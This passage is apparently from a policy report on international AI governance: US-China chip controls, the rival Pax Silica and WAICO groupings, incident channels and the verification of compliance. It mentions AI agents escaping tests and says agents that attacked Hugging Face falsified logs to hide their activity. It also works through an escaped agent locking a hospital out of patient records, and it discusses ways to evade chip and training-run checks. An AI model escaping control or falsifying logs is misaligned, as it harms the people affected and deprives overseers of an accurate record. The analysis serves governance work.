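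The size of the gap will take longer to interpret. Laboratories can keep using the chips they already have, and the licence deadline for data centres falls in February, so figures from early 2027 would mostly reflect older access. If the gap widened and stayed wide until the end of that year, supporters of controls would have the better case. If it widened and then shrank as Chinese companies trained strong models on Huawei's Ascend chips, the critics would. Outsiders would still need evidence of which chips the companies had used, because smuggled Nvidia hardware could make Huawei look more successful than it was.

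Neither result would show that the lead produces restraint. To show that, Washington would have to give up some of that lead by slowing its own developers. If Chinese negotiators ask for chips when the two governments discuss AI safety, the controls still give Washington something to trade. If they stop asking, that part of the critics' prediction will have come true.

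## Rival AI organisations and the countries between them

Most governments can neither impose chip controls nor build a frontier model, but the United States and China both want them as partners. In less than a year, each founded a grouping to attract them. The United States leads Pax Silica, a coalition on AI supply chains, and China hosts the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). The groupings have quite different tasks, and several governments deal with both sides, although commentators often describe the two as rival blocs.

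### Pax Silica

The coalition began at a meeting in Washington in December 2025, but accounts differ on who signed its founding declaration there. VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026) lists the United States, Japan, Australia, Singapore, South Korea and Israel. *Pax Silica*, published by the South Korean broadcaster KBS World within days of the meeting, adds the United Kingdom and notes that the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and the Netherlands attended without signing. The earlier KBS account is probably right, which would make seven founders.

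The founders agreed to cooperate on software, data infrastructure, semiconductors and the refining of minerals. They also wanted to reduce "coercive dependencies", meaning reliance that suppliers could use to pressure other countries. The State Department said at the time that it did not mean to isolate any one country.

Pax Silica had 24 signatories by the end of a second summit in June 2026, according to *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026). The ten newest were Argentina, Chile, Costa Rica, El Salvador, Germany, Greece, Kazakhstan, the Netherlands, Panama and the European Union. Taiwan endorsed the principles in a separate statement, presumably to spare other governments from signing beside one they do not recognise. In November The Standard put the total at 26.

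The coalition has a little money to spend. In July the State Department invited bids for three projects worth between $1 million and $50 million each. The first task is a system that certifies where shipments of chips and minerals come from and speeds them through customs. Panama's ports will try out the system, which could also make smuggled chips easier to spot.

On 15 November 2026, days before Trump met Xi in Shenzhen, ten of the 26 signed the San Francisco Declaration on the Secure Foundations of Enduring Prosperity. They were the United States, Australia, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea, the UAE and the United Kingdom. They declared that economic security is fundamental to national security and that they share the task of protecting sensitive technologies and critical infrastructure, including ports, energy and communications (reprinted in Tulsa Today, *Secure Foundations*,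 2026).

The document defines sensitive technologies as those that would give "hostile actors" a meaningful military or intelligence advantage, or undue economic leverage, if they stole or otherwise acquired them. Tseng, a reporter for The Epoch Times, quotes the phrase and notes that the document does not name China. Each government is therefore left to decide who counts as a hostile actor. The United States would surely include China, but Singapore would be reluctant to name any country.

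The Declaration has no legal force, so a signatory that let smuggled chips pass through its ports would break no obligation, though it would be embarrassed. Much depends on five proposed working groups, which would cover policies to encourage innovation, the use of AI in key industries, supply chains, secure trading hubs, and AI security and resilience. WAM's *Omran Sharaf participates in Pax Silica Founders Retreat in San Francisco* (2026) reports that officials discussed what the groups could deliver within six months. The first results should therefore appear around May 2027. None of the groups has the stated task of limiting how capable AI may become.

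The 16 participants that did not sign include the Netherlands, where ASML is based. The Dutch government already controls ASML's exports under its own law, so the lack of a Dutch signature may make little practical difference to China. But it suggests that governments find it easier to join Pax Silica than to endorse everything Washington adds to it.

### The World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization

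Chinese premier Li Qiang proposed WAICO in July 2025. On 16 July 2026, representatives of 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) describes WAICO as an independent intergovernmental organisation that will promote cooperation and global governance on AI.

Published counts of the World AI Cooperation Organisation's members range from 29 to 38, mainly because they come from different dates. Brunei, Dominica, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Vietnam signed on 30 and 31 July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). Those eight brought the total to 37. By 9 November the Chinese foreign ministry counted 38 founding members, according to Xinhua's *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织* (曹 and 孙, 2026), though the ministry's spokesman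 did not name the newest one.

All of these figures count countries that have signed the agreement, but signatories must still ratify it. China's legislature did so on 6 November, as Beijing Daily's *全国人民代表大会常务委员会关于批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》的决定* (2026) shows, making China the first country to ratify. The spokesman still spoke of preparing the organisation and getting it running. In early November, WAICO had a headquarters city and 38 signatories, 37 of which had not yet ratified the agreement.

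The most detailed description of WAICO's tasks is in *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*, from SESEC, a project through which European standards bodies follow developments in China. According to SESEC, WAICO will have a Council that makes decisions and a Secretariat that carries them out. Its first priority is capacity building, which covers training, joint research and wider access to AI for developing countries. It will also match countries that need AI systems with those that supply them, encourage open-source projects, and support the UN's work on AI.

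Neither SESEC nor the foreign ministry mentions any limit on training, capability or the release of models, or any system of inspection. Such a provision would be the most important in the agreement, and Beijing would have every reason to publicise it, so the agreement very probably contains none. The agreement does commit members to respect national sovereignty, which a government could cite against a later proposal to inspect its laboratories.

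WAICO has a more ambitious legal form than Pax Silica because it rests on a treaty, while Pax Silica rests on political declarations. But a treaty can require very little of its members. A country that joins WAICO might have to pay dues and attend meetings but would still be free to build whatever AI it liked.

SESEC cites a Chinese estimate that the 37 members cover nearly half of the world's land and population. The population share is closer to 40 per cent according to UN figures, and China alone accounts for more than two-fifths of the members' total. Most of the other members have little AI industry. SESEC asks whether their participation will produce real pluralism or the adoption of Chinese-led standards. Those standards could be adopted without any decision by the Council, since officials who learn to test AI with Chinese tools will probably keep using them.

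### Which countries have joined what

The table shows where the countries most often described as undecided stood in early December 2026. BRICS is a group of large emerging economies that includes China and Russia.

| Country | Pax Silica | San Francisco Declaration | WAICO | A tie to the other side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kazakhstan | Yes | No | Yes | Belongs to both groupings |
| Singapore | Yes, as a founder | Yes | No | Discussed AI cooperation with Beijing in November |
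| Australia | Yes, as a founder | Yes | No | Agreed to an AI dialogue with Beijing in November |
| India | Yes | Yes | No | Belongs to BRICS |
| UAE | Yes | Yes | No | Belongs to BRICS |
| Brazil | No known signature | No | Yes | Attended the G7 summit at Évian as a guest |
| Indonesia | No known signature | No | Yes | Buys American chips under licence |
| Malaysia | No known signature | No | Yes | Hosts large data centres with American chips |

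Kazakhstan has joined both groupings. It became a Pax Silica partner at the June summit, and its deputy prime minister, Zhaslan Madiyev, signed the WAICO agreement three weeks later. President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev went to Shanghai and said WAICO could become a leading institution in shaping AI worldwide, according to KBC's *First global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization*. Kazakhstan mines many of the metals that Pax Silica's members want, and it has long borders with both Russia and China. Neither grouping's published terms forbid joining the other.

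Still, Kazakhstan is the only country confirmed as a member of both groupings. Most governments that want good relations with both powers have joined one grouping and kept up contact with the other side separately. Within days of signing the San Francisco Declaration, the leaders of Australia and Singapore met Chinese leaders. Anthony Albanese, the Australian prime minister, agreed to a regular dialogue with Beijing on AI safety and governance. Lawrence Wong of Singapore spoke of practical cooperation on AI in healthcare and manufacturing. According to an editorial in The Standard, which reports both meetings, Singapore also wants its systems to work with both American and Chinese AI.

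Among WAICO members, Brazil sent cabinet minister Esther Dweck to the signing, according to Brasil de Fato's *China é o primeiro país a ratificar criação de Organização Mundial* (2026). The coordinating minister for economic affairs signed for Indonesia, which suggests that the government saw WAICO mainly as a source of investment and technology.

India has moved further towards Washington than any other large developing country, but its diplomats have long argued that AI governance must not freeze the gap in capabilities, a position that sounds closer to Beijing's than to Washington's. The UAE has also moved towards Washington and seems to have gained from it. The United States relaxed its limits on AI chips for the UAE after Emirati support in the Iran conflict, according to a headline carried alongside MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *29 Countries Agree to Establish World AI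 Cooperation Organization*.

Countries from both groupings signed September's Call for Control of Frontier AI Models. Australia, Singapore and the UAE signed it, as did Kenya and South Africa from WAICO. Kazakhstan also signed.

### Why governments keep ties with both

Each power controls things that the other cannot easily replace. The United States holds roughly 75 per cent of the capacity in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, China holds 15 per cent, and all other countries share about 10 per cent, according to a UN scientific panel whose report Tanner and colleagues summarise. A government that wants a large data centre soon will probably have to buy American chips or rent them from an American cloud company.

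China offers free open-weight models. A health ministry can run one on its own servers and keep using it whatever Washington or Beijing later decides. That guarantee became more attractive after Anthropic's shutdown in June. The ministry still has to pay for the servers, and it may worry about political bias or hidden flaws in a Chinese model. But it can test the model more thoroughly than one it only rents.

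The chip supply chain also runs through China at an earlier stage, the refining of minerals. The Standard cites the International Energy Agency's finding that China is the leading refiner of 19 of 20 strategic minerals, with an average share of about 70 per cent. Pax Silica has recruited countries with mines, such as Australia, Chile and Argentina, but ore is of little use to a chipmaker until someone refines it. If demand stayed the same, other countries would have to refine two-thirds more than they do now to raise their share from 30 per cent to 50, and new refineries take years to build.

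Governments also want a say in the rules. Before the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in July 2026, organisers collected more than 1,500 written submissions. Tanner and colleagues report that governments were the only group of contributors to rank capacity building first, while most of the other groups put safety first. A country with few AI engineers will understandably care more about training engineers than about the behaviour of models it does not have. This helps explain the appeal of WAICO, since China made training its first task.

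*A Political Pact Cannot Put Brakes on Global AI Cooperation*, published in China's state-run Science and Technology Daily, cites a report by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank. The report found that many middle powers are "joining everything" instead of choosing sides. A Chinese state newspaper has an obvious reason to pick that quotation, but it describes Kazakhstan well.

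Southeast Asian governments work with rival powers as a deliberate strategy. *Beyond the AI arms race* (Turbov, 2026) describes how their regional association, ASEAN, works with Washington on technical standards, with Beijing on its AI governance initiative and with Delhi on infrastructure, without fully adopting anyone's programme. Turbov argues that Western officials mistake this for indecision. He may be right, though the strategy only works while neither Washington nor Beijing makes its help conditional on refusing the other's.

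### What a full division would cost the economy

Science and Technology Daily warns that cutting China out of supply chains would raise costs and slow development, but it gives no figures. The best-known estimates come from *Sizing Up the Effects of Technological Decoupling* (2021), by Diego Cerdeiro and colleagues at the International Monetary Fund (IMF). They modelled a world in which the main technological powers stop trading high-tech goods with each other. Countries lose income because they trade less, their workers move into less productive industries, and they learn less from foreign inventions. In the costlier scenarios, other countries also have to choose a side, and many economies lose around 5 per cent of their output.

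For a country that produces $400 billion a year, that would be:

0.05 × $400 billion = $20 billion a year

The State Department offered at most $150 million in its July call for Pax Silica projects. No plausible increase in that fund would compensate even one of the countries between the rival blocs for losing its technology trade with China.

Later IMF work shows how much the result depends on the assumptions. *Geoeconomic Fragmentation and the Future of Multilateralism*, a staff paper of January 2023, put the long-run cost of barriers to trade in general at between 0.2 per cent of world output if the division is limited and about 7 per cent if it is severe. With technological decoupling added, some countries could lose 8 to 12 per cent. The high figures assume a split across much of the world economy, which is a far larger change than an AI accord without China.

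These estimates also fit AI poorly, because the 2021 model covers high-tech trade as a whole and predates ChatGPT. If AI drives much of future growth, a country confined to the weaker half of the technology could lose more than the model suggests. It might also lose less, because open-weight models cross borders without passing through customs. The strongest economic reason to hedge is that a country that could keep trading with both sides would avoid most of the loss, and might even win business from companies that needed a neutral place to operate.

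### What it would cost in safety

Nobody has a comparable estimate of the damage to safety. Some of the damage is easy to foresee, such as warnings not reaching everyone who needs them. The Pax Silica working group on security might become a useful place to report escaped agents, but Singapore would then hear about an incident while Malaysia might not. Data centres in Singapore and in Johor, the Malaysian state across the strait, serve many of the same customers, and an agent that reached one could quickly try the other. In mid-November, with the incident channel not yet working, Washington and Beijing still relied mostly on direct contact between senior officials, VOA reported.

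The US and China are already developing tests for AI models separately. Tanner and colleagues note that the US government's testing centre has agreements with five large American developers to evaluate their models before release. They also note that in July the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state research institute, launched an international initiative to pool tests and resources for evaluating models.

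Two sets of tests would not be a bad thing if both sides shared the results. Suppose that each set catches 80 per cent of dangerous models, and that the two miss different ones purely by chance. A model that had to pass both would slip through only 4 per cent of the time:

0.20 × 0.20 = 0.04

If each side uses only its own test, it misses 20 per cent of the dangers. Sharing results would help less in practice, because testers on both sides read the same research and would overlook some of the same dangers. It would not help at all if governments treated the other side's results as propaganda.

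Turbov is more optimistic that different systems can work together. With colleagues at the University of Cambridge, he studied 1,041 policy documents from major international bodies, including the UN, NATO, the African Union and the G20. He had expected the bodies to split along political lines, but they mostly wanted the same things, such as accountability, data protection and security. Governments could therefore accept each other's rules as equivalent if those rules achieved the same result by different means. ASEAN, for example, wants people to know when AI affects a decision about them, while APEC relies on officials to approve such uses in advance.

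This is evidence that the world has not yet divided over AI governance, but it is weaker evidence about frontier AI. Officials can agree that AI should be secure without agreeing on how to test whether an agent can escape. Two such tests are equivalent only if they flag the same agents, and someone would have to run both on the same models to check.

The hardest safety problem is that a refusal by one side may achieve little. American companies might decline to sell a model that is very good at breaking into networks to a government that cannot keep it secure. But if a Chinese developer published the weights of a similar model, that government could download it. Given the recent gap between American and Chinese models, the refusal would delay the government's access by about half a year. The reverse could happen too, since American companies also publish open-weight models. In a divided world,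 a determined buyer could get whatever the looser side's rules allowed, and the stricter side's companies would complain that they were losing customers for nothing.

Countries already face some of these problems, because no common system of warnings or tests exists today. A full split would mainly make such a system harder to build.

### Whether these are Cold War blocs

The Standard wrote in an editorial that the two groupings "eerily echo NATO and the Warsaw Pact", though it also listed the differences. Some features support the comparison. Each superpower leads one grouping and is absent from the other. The San Francisco signatories call themselves "aligned partners" in a "common cause", and Beijing responded by condemning "exclusive groupings".

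NATO's members promised to treat an attack on one as an attack on all, and the members of Pax Silica and WAICO have made no comparable promise. CoCom is a closer match for Pax Silica because it also dealt with technology and had no treaty. But any CoCom member could block another's sale. Pax Silica's declarations give members no such veto, so if India sold a sensitive component to a Chinese buyer, the others could only protest.

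The two groups also have different purposes. Pax Silica deals with supply chains among partners and WAICO mostly with access and training for developing countries, whereas NATO and the Warsaw Pact prepared to fight each other. A government can want both, as Kazakhstan evidently does. Trade links are also closer than they were in the Cold War. China is the largest trading partner of Australia, Japan and South Korea, all founders of Pax Silica, while Western countries did only a small part of their trade with the Soviet bloc.

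The term "Cold War blocs" fits the current groupings poorly, but they could still become more rigid. Pax Silica's working groups might draw up a common list of forbidden exports, or WAICO might adopt Chinese tests that American companies cannot pass. Either change would appear in documents that governments would have to sign, so hesitant members could refuse.

Third countries are less able to refuse American export rules, which take effect without their signature. Singapore helped found Pax Silica and signed the San Francisco Declaration, while Malaysia joined WAICO. Washington's November rule on chip exports covers both countries.

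## Ways to bring China in, and how compliance could be checked

Governments that want China in an AI accord have four main routes. The United States and China could make an agreement that other countries join later. A coalition of democracies could publish entry terms that China might meet. The UN could create a body open to every country. Or governments could split the rules into layers, opening a few narrow rules on extreme dangers to every country while keeping trade and access to models within groups.

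| Route | What it asks of Beijing | What it offers Beijing | Where it could fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| US–China agreement | Duties that also bind the United States | Equal status and a direct line to Washington | A quarrel over trade or Taiwan could end it |
| Coalition with entry terms | Standards that others wrote, and outside audits | Access to markets and perhaps chips | Members may refuse China whatever it does |
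| Universal UN body | Very little at first | A vote, in the setting it prefers | Washington refuses, and the body has no power over developers |
| Separate layers | A few narrow duties | A say in safety rules without limits on its AI industry | The narrow rules may leave the most dangerous work alone |

### The talks between Washington and Beijing

Washington and Beijing have already started on a bilateral approach. Biden administration officials met Chinese counterparts in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI risks, but the two sides never held a second round. Trump and Xi revived the idea in Beijing in May 2026. ChinaFile's *Are There Any Good Ideas for AI Governance?* reports that Bessent said there that the two countries would begin discussing AI and draw up a protocol. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports that former US officials argued talks would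 also give Washington insight into China's progress and vulnerabilities. This gives Beijing one reason to be careful about what it says in them.

The first session of the US-China AI dialogue took place in September, during the eighth round of trade talks. China's commerce ministry described the session as part of the two countries' mechanism for economic and trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026). This gives the AI dialogue senior negotiators who meet often, but it also ties AI safety to tariffs. The trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027, and if it collapsed, the officials responsible for the AI dialogue would also be managing a trade war.

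Trump played down the subject before Xi's visit to Washington that month, writing that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China agreed (Khaleej Times, *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents*, 2026). The two governments then announced the incident channel and faster work on military crisis communications (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, pointed out that they did not explain which incidents would count or what each side would tell the other.

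In November, shortly before the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent said the two countries were still establishing the channel. He also expected them to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). China's account of the meeting included a promise of greater cooperation on AI, but Washington had not published one when NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War* appeared. Neither government is known to have held the session planned for November or to have named the offices that will run the channel.

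Trump made one encouraging remark after the meeting, saying that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes" and would work on them together (Frudd 2026, *Bessent*). In Shenzhen he had rejected "any form of globalist regulation". The two statements are compatible if he objects to many countries writing the rules but not to two of them doing so. His remark after the meeting may also have only described a friendly conversation.

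Choosing the offices is difficult. In both countries, different people often have the expertise in testing AI models and the authority to act, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities of the Coming U.S.-China AI*. Several US agencies share responsibility, including the Treasury, the State Department and the National Security Agency, but none is clearly in charge. A Chinese official who called about an escaped AI agent might reach someone who could not order an American company to act.

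Trump and Xi have another chance at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December. Trump said Xi would attend (Interfax, 2026, *Cи Цзиньпин примет участие в G20 во Флориде*). It would be their fourth meeting since May. In July, sources described the summit as a backdrop for that meeting, with a reduced agenda for everyone else (Patrick, 2026, *G20 summit in Miami perfect 'backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting'*). By 5 December, neither government had announced any AI agreement for Miami. Naming the two offices and setting a date for the next session would be a modest result, but the channel needs both to work.

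### An escaped agent in a hospital

Suppose an AI agent escapes from a test at a company in California, enters a hospital's network in Chengdu and locks doctors out of patient records. Kyle Chan, a Brookings researcher, told VOA that the channel should cover similar incidents, such as an accidental AI cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

The hospital would notice first, and under the Chinese reporting rules described earlier, it would have one or four hours to tell the authorities, depending on whether it counts as critical infrastructure. But the attack might seem to come from rented servers in a third country, so Chinese officials would not know whether the cause was an accident, a criminal or the US government.

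The Californian company might not know what happened. The agents that attacked Hugging Face tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs. If the company did find out, California's 2025 law would give it 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's emergency office, or 24 hours if there were an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Loss of control counts under that law only if it causes death or injury, so a few hours without patient records might not qualify. Even a compulsory report would go to the state government, not to the officials who would call Beijing.

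Once both countries had a national reporting duty, they could agree on the threshold for a warning. Experts who spoke to VOA suggested several thresholds. Triolo thought unauthorised access by an agent was a likely trigger, whether or not it did damage. Chan would focus on serious physical or economic harm. Melanie Sisson, also at Brookings, said both leaders should quickly hear of an incident affecting nuclear command systems or similarly critical infrastructure.

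These suggestions could be combined. For example, technical staff might send a written notice within 24 hours of any unauthorised entry, and telephone within an hour if an essential service had failed or the agent was still active. They would alert the leaders only for something like a threat to nuclear command. In the Chengdu case, they would telephone within the hour.

The American official would need to say when the agent escaped, which network addresses it used, what passwords it had taken and how to stop it. The company could keep secret its model's weights, its training methods and what it was testing. In return, Chinese officials would confirm which systems the agent had reached. They would hesitate to share the hospital's full records, because these would also show American intelligence how to break in again. Triolo told VOA that whether the channel lasted would depend on how well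 it protected sensitive information.

A government could also abuse the channel by calling a deliberate attack an accident. The recipient could partly test the claim. If the Americans correctly predicted which machines the agent would try next, or revoked its access and it stopped, their claim would be more credible. This test would not work for an agent built on an open-weight model and run by an unknown person, because the developer could neither see it nor switch it off.

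An agreement to talk does not guarantee that anyone will answer. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his US counterpart. Washington and Moscow have had a more specific duty since 1971, when they agreed to notify each other immediately of any accident that might detonate a nuclear weapon. An AI agreement could include a similar duty to report AI accidents, so that failing to notify the other side would violate the agreement.

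### Giving other countries a say

A deal between two powers could subject other countries to rules they did not write. This objection is strongest when the rules restrict those countries. For example, if the United States and China agreed not to sell advanced models to governments without approved security, Kenya could lose access without having had a vote. Kenya would bear little of the burden if the two agreed only to limit their own largest training runs, and it would also benefit from the lower risk.

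Other countries also tend to gain influence when the major powers want their signatures. After the United States and the Soviet Union presented matching drafts of the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1967, countries without nuclear weapons won stronger wording on peaceful nuclear technology and disarmament. The nuclear-weapon states have done less to disarm than those countries hoped, so a promise in the text is not enough. A US–China accord could instead give later members a vote on any rule that applied to them.

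### Entry terms for a coalition

A coalition of democracies would not need China's consent to start. Robert Trager, Ben Harack and colleagues set out a detailed version in *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023). An international organisation would certify countries, not individual companies, if their governments enforced agreed safety standards. Members would refuse to import goods whose supply chains used AI from uncertified countries, and could refuse to export AI chips to those countries. Trager and colleagues drew partly on aviation, where an international body audits how well each country supervises its airlines.

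Certifying countries would save inspectors from examining every product, and published terms would show Beijing exactly what it had to do. The proposal covers only civilian AI, so it would not require China to open its military programmes. But Chinese companies increasingly use AI to design and make ordinary goods, so a strict import ban would cover much of China's trade. The European Union alone imports more than €500 billion of Chinese goods a year and is very unlikely to stop. A ban only on AI services would be more believable but would put less pressure on Beijing.

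The United States might not qualify either. Trump's accord with six companies is voluntary, while China already requires security assessments before many public launches. If the standards included legally required testing, China could be closer to certification than the United States, which is expected to lead the coalition. If the terms required a democratic government, China would have no reason to adopt the others.

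### The United Nations panel and dialogue

The UN's process is the most inclusive, but it is limited. In August 2025 the General Assembly created an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, without a vote. The panel's 40 members serve three-year terms as individuals, not as government representatives, and no more than two can come from the same country. They assess existing research on AI's risks and benefits and publish a yearly report, but they cannot inspect laboratories or tell governments what to do. Their mandate also excludes military AI.

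In February 2026 the UN General Assembly approved the members of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. The panel still includes two Americans and two Chinese, so it can give both countries a shared account of the evidence even if the US government ignores it. That could make it easier to agree on what counts as a dangerous capability, although the panel would have to rely on whatever developers chose to publish.

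Governments discuss the findings at the Global Dialogue, which first met in Geneva in July 2026. Tanner and colleagues expect the second session to be held in New York in May 2027. Taking part requires almost nothing of Beijing and gives it an audience of developing countries that want training and access to AI. China's participation is therefore weak evidence of whether it would accept limits.

Werbach (2025), in *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0*, argued that American hostility would increase China's influence in international organisations but might make those organisations less influential. A UN treaty on AI without the United States could end up like the treaty banning nuclear weapons, which 122 countries voted to adopt in 2017 but no country with nuclear weapons has joined.

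### Separate layers

Governments could avoid some of these problems by splitting the issues across separate agreements. A narrow agreement open to all countries might require them to warn each other about escaped AI agents, keep AI from helping anyone make biological weapons, and accept a common test for whether agents can escape. Smaller groups of countries would handle chip sales, market access and subsidies among themselves. The nuclear system already works somewhat like this, with a restricted group of suppliers alongside an agency that nearly every country belongs to.

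The closest precedent is the response to the Chernobyl disaster of 26 April 1986. The Soviet Union said nothing to other countries until detectors in Sweden picked up radiation two days later. By 26 September, governments had adopted a convention that requires a country to notify others of a nuclear accident that could affect them, and the United States, the Soviet Union and China all signed it that day, during the Cold War. It succeeded quickly because it required only information that neighbours obviously needed, and gave no country an advantage over another. The convention did not make reactors safer by itself.

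For AI, the two layers could interfere with each other. If a Chinese laboratory reported that its agent had escaped, someone in Washington would probably cite the report as a reason to tighten export controls, and the laboratory would keep quiet the next time. American pilots who report their own mistakes to a system run by NASA can usually avoid a penalty, because regulators decided they needed the information more than the fines. Members of an AI accord could similarly promise not to base trade restrictions on voluntary safety reports.

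Separate layers are probably the easiest arrangement to start, since Beijing and Washington could accept them without resolving the dispute over chips. But narrow rules would not stop either country from building more capable systems. Liu Chong's proposal for jointly defined halts to training would go further, but each government would need to know whether the other had stopped.

### Counting chips and data centres

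In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Mauricio Baker and colleagues used published research and 18 expert interviews to examine how governments could check each other's large AI projects. They identified six largely independent layers of verification. One uses security features inside chips, two use monitoring devices attached to chips, and three rely on people, including whistleblowers. Many of the technologies do not exist yet or have not been tested against a determined opponent.

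Inspectors would start by finding out how many advanced chips each country had and where. They could do much of this now, because manufacturers keep records of production and sales, and satellites can spot large data centres by their cooling equipment and power lines. If each chip needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling, the 20,000 chips in the hypothetical training run described earlier would draw 28 megawatts, as much as a small town. A cheater could hide more easily by using 2,000 chips and less than 3 megawatts, but training would then take more than two years.

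Satellites can't count the chips inside a building, so inspectors would have to go in. They would not need to check every chip. Suppose a company declares 100,000 chips but has secretly moved 1 per cent of them elsewhere. If inspectors choose 300 declared chips at random, the chance that at least one is missing is:

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ = 0.95

This works only for declared chips. Smugglers have brought Nvidia hardware into China, and outsiders can only estimate how many chips Huawei's suppliers make. Inspectors would therefore need access to the factories too, and they still wouldn't know how many chips China had from earlier years. The IAEA dealt with a similar problem in South Africa, which built six nuclear weapons and dismantled them before it joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991. Inspectors used old operating records to work out how much uranium the country had enriched, and they succeeded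 largely because the government decided to help them.

Chips resemble nuclear material in being scarce, expensive and hard to make. They differ in ways that mostly make an inspector's job harder.

| | Nuclear material | AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| What inspectors count | Kilograms of uranium or plutonium | Individual chips with serial numbers |
| Amount that matters | Fairly stable, such as 8 kg of plutonium | Falls as chips and training methods improve |
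| Traces of past use | Tiny particles can remain for years | A chip keeps no reliable trace of an erased training run |
| Useful life | Thousands of years or more | Usually several years |
| What a cheater can copy | Nothing, since every bomb needs more material | The finished model, as often as desired |

The number of missing chips that matters could fall very quickly. At the practical speed of 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second per chip, a run of 10²⁶ operations over 90 days would need about 32,000 chips. Suppose better methods cut the operations needed for the same capability to a third each year. After two years, about 3,600 chips would be enough, or about 700 if new chips were also five times faster. Inspections designed to detect 32,000 missing chips could then miss a much smaller group that was large enough to reach the same capability.

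The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that wants governments to prevent superintelligence for now, took the opposite approach in a draft treaty of November 2025. The treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require monitoring of any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s. At the same practical speed, 16 H100s would need about five years to reach the training limit. The low monitoring threshold leaves a large safety margin, but inspectors would have to watch university laboratories and small companies as well as the big developers.

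Chips might also report their own location. A trusted server sends a chip a coded question and times the reply. Since no signal travels faster than light, a chip that answers within two thousandths of a second must be less than 300 kilometres away. Nvidia has developed software for checking location, but distrust is a bigger obstacle than the technology. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over suspected back doors in its H20 chip. The American government would be just as suspicious of a security feature designed by Huawei.

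### Checking declared training runs

Once inspectors know where the chips are, they need to know what the chips are doing. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), also from MIRI, describes re-running a declared task to confirm that it happened as stated. The basic procedure has several steps:

1. The developer saves its model at regular points during training and gives inspectors a short digital fingerprint of each copy, along with fingerprints of the code and data. Changing any of these files would change its fingerprint.
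2. Inspectors choose some intervals at random after the developer has submitted the fingerprints.
3. A computer that both sides trust starts from the saved copy at the beginning of each interval, repeats the training and compares the result with the next copy.
4. Inspectors add up all the declared work and check that it accounts for the time of every chip they counted.

They would need to repeat very little of the run. If the developer had lied about 5 per cent of the intervals, checking 60 at random would catch the lie about 95 per cent of the time, because 1 − 0.95⁶⁰ = 0.95. In a run with 10,000 intervals, that is 0.6 per cent of the work. The comparison would have to tolerate small differences, since two machines can round the same calculation differently, and a clever cheater might hide something within that tolerance.

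Researchers can already re-run ordinary training on a small scale. Newer methods, in which a model learns from its own attempts at a task, are harder to re-run. Much of that work also looks like running a finished model for customers, so a developer might declare that a data centre was answering customers' questions when it was producing training data for the next model. Inspectors would therefore have to sample the work declared as customer use as well, and some of it would contain private conversations.

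### Inspecting a model without seeing its weights

Chatham House, a British think tank, has argued that China cannot accept third-party access to model weights and training. The claim is persuasive if access means that an American inspector could copy a Chinese company's files. American companies would refuse a Chinese inspector the same access. The claim is less persuasive for open-weight models, whose weights are already public, though Chinese companies still keep their training methods secret.

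The two sides could try to learn whether a model obeyed the rules without learning anything else about it. For example, they could build a sealed test centre together. The developer would load its model, a computer would run the agreed tests, and inspectors would receive only "pass" or "fail". The developer could then watch the inspectors wipe or destroy the computer's memory.

The company would still fear that a device supplied by the inspectors was copying its weights, and the inspectors would fear that one supplied by the company always reported a pass. One remedy is to build several identical devices, then have the company choose one to use and the inspectors choose others to take apart. From 1996 to 2002, the United States, Russia and the IAEA developed equipment on similar principles to check plutonium from weapons without revealing a warhead's design. The prototypes worked, but governments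 never used the system.

Some advanced chips can already encrypt a model while it runs and sign a statement identifying the software they are using. These features help a bank that rents a server from a cloud company it mostly trusts, but they are less reliable against a government that owns the building where the chips are kept. In October 2025, researchers showed that someone with physical access could defeat several such systems, including part of Nvidia's, with equipment costing less than $1,000. MIRI's verification report assumes that a state might spend billions of dollars to evade checks.

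Chatham House may be right about the inspections that are possible today. But it is too early to say that China could never accept any outside check, because engineers have not finished building checks that would protect its secrets, and no government has offered one.

### Employees who report violations

None of the methods that examine chips would detect a secret data centre full of undeclared ones. The engineers and technicians working there would know about it, which is why Baker and colleagues combine technical checks with whistleblower programmes.

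Suppose 200 people know about a secret project, and each has a 1 per cent chance of reporting it in a given year. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one reports it that year is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87 per cent. In practice their decisions would not be independent. A government would choose loyal staff, watch them closely and punish the first person who spoke. Mordechai Vanunu, who revealed details of Israel's nuclear weapons programme to a British newspaper in 1986, spent 18 years in prison.

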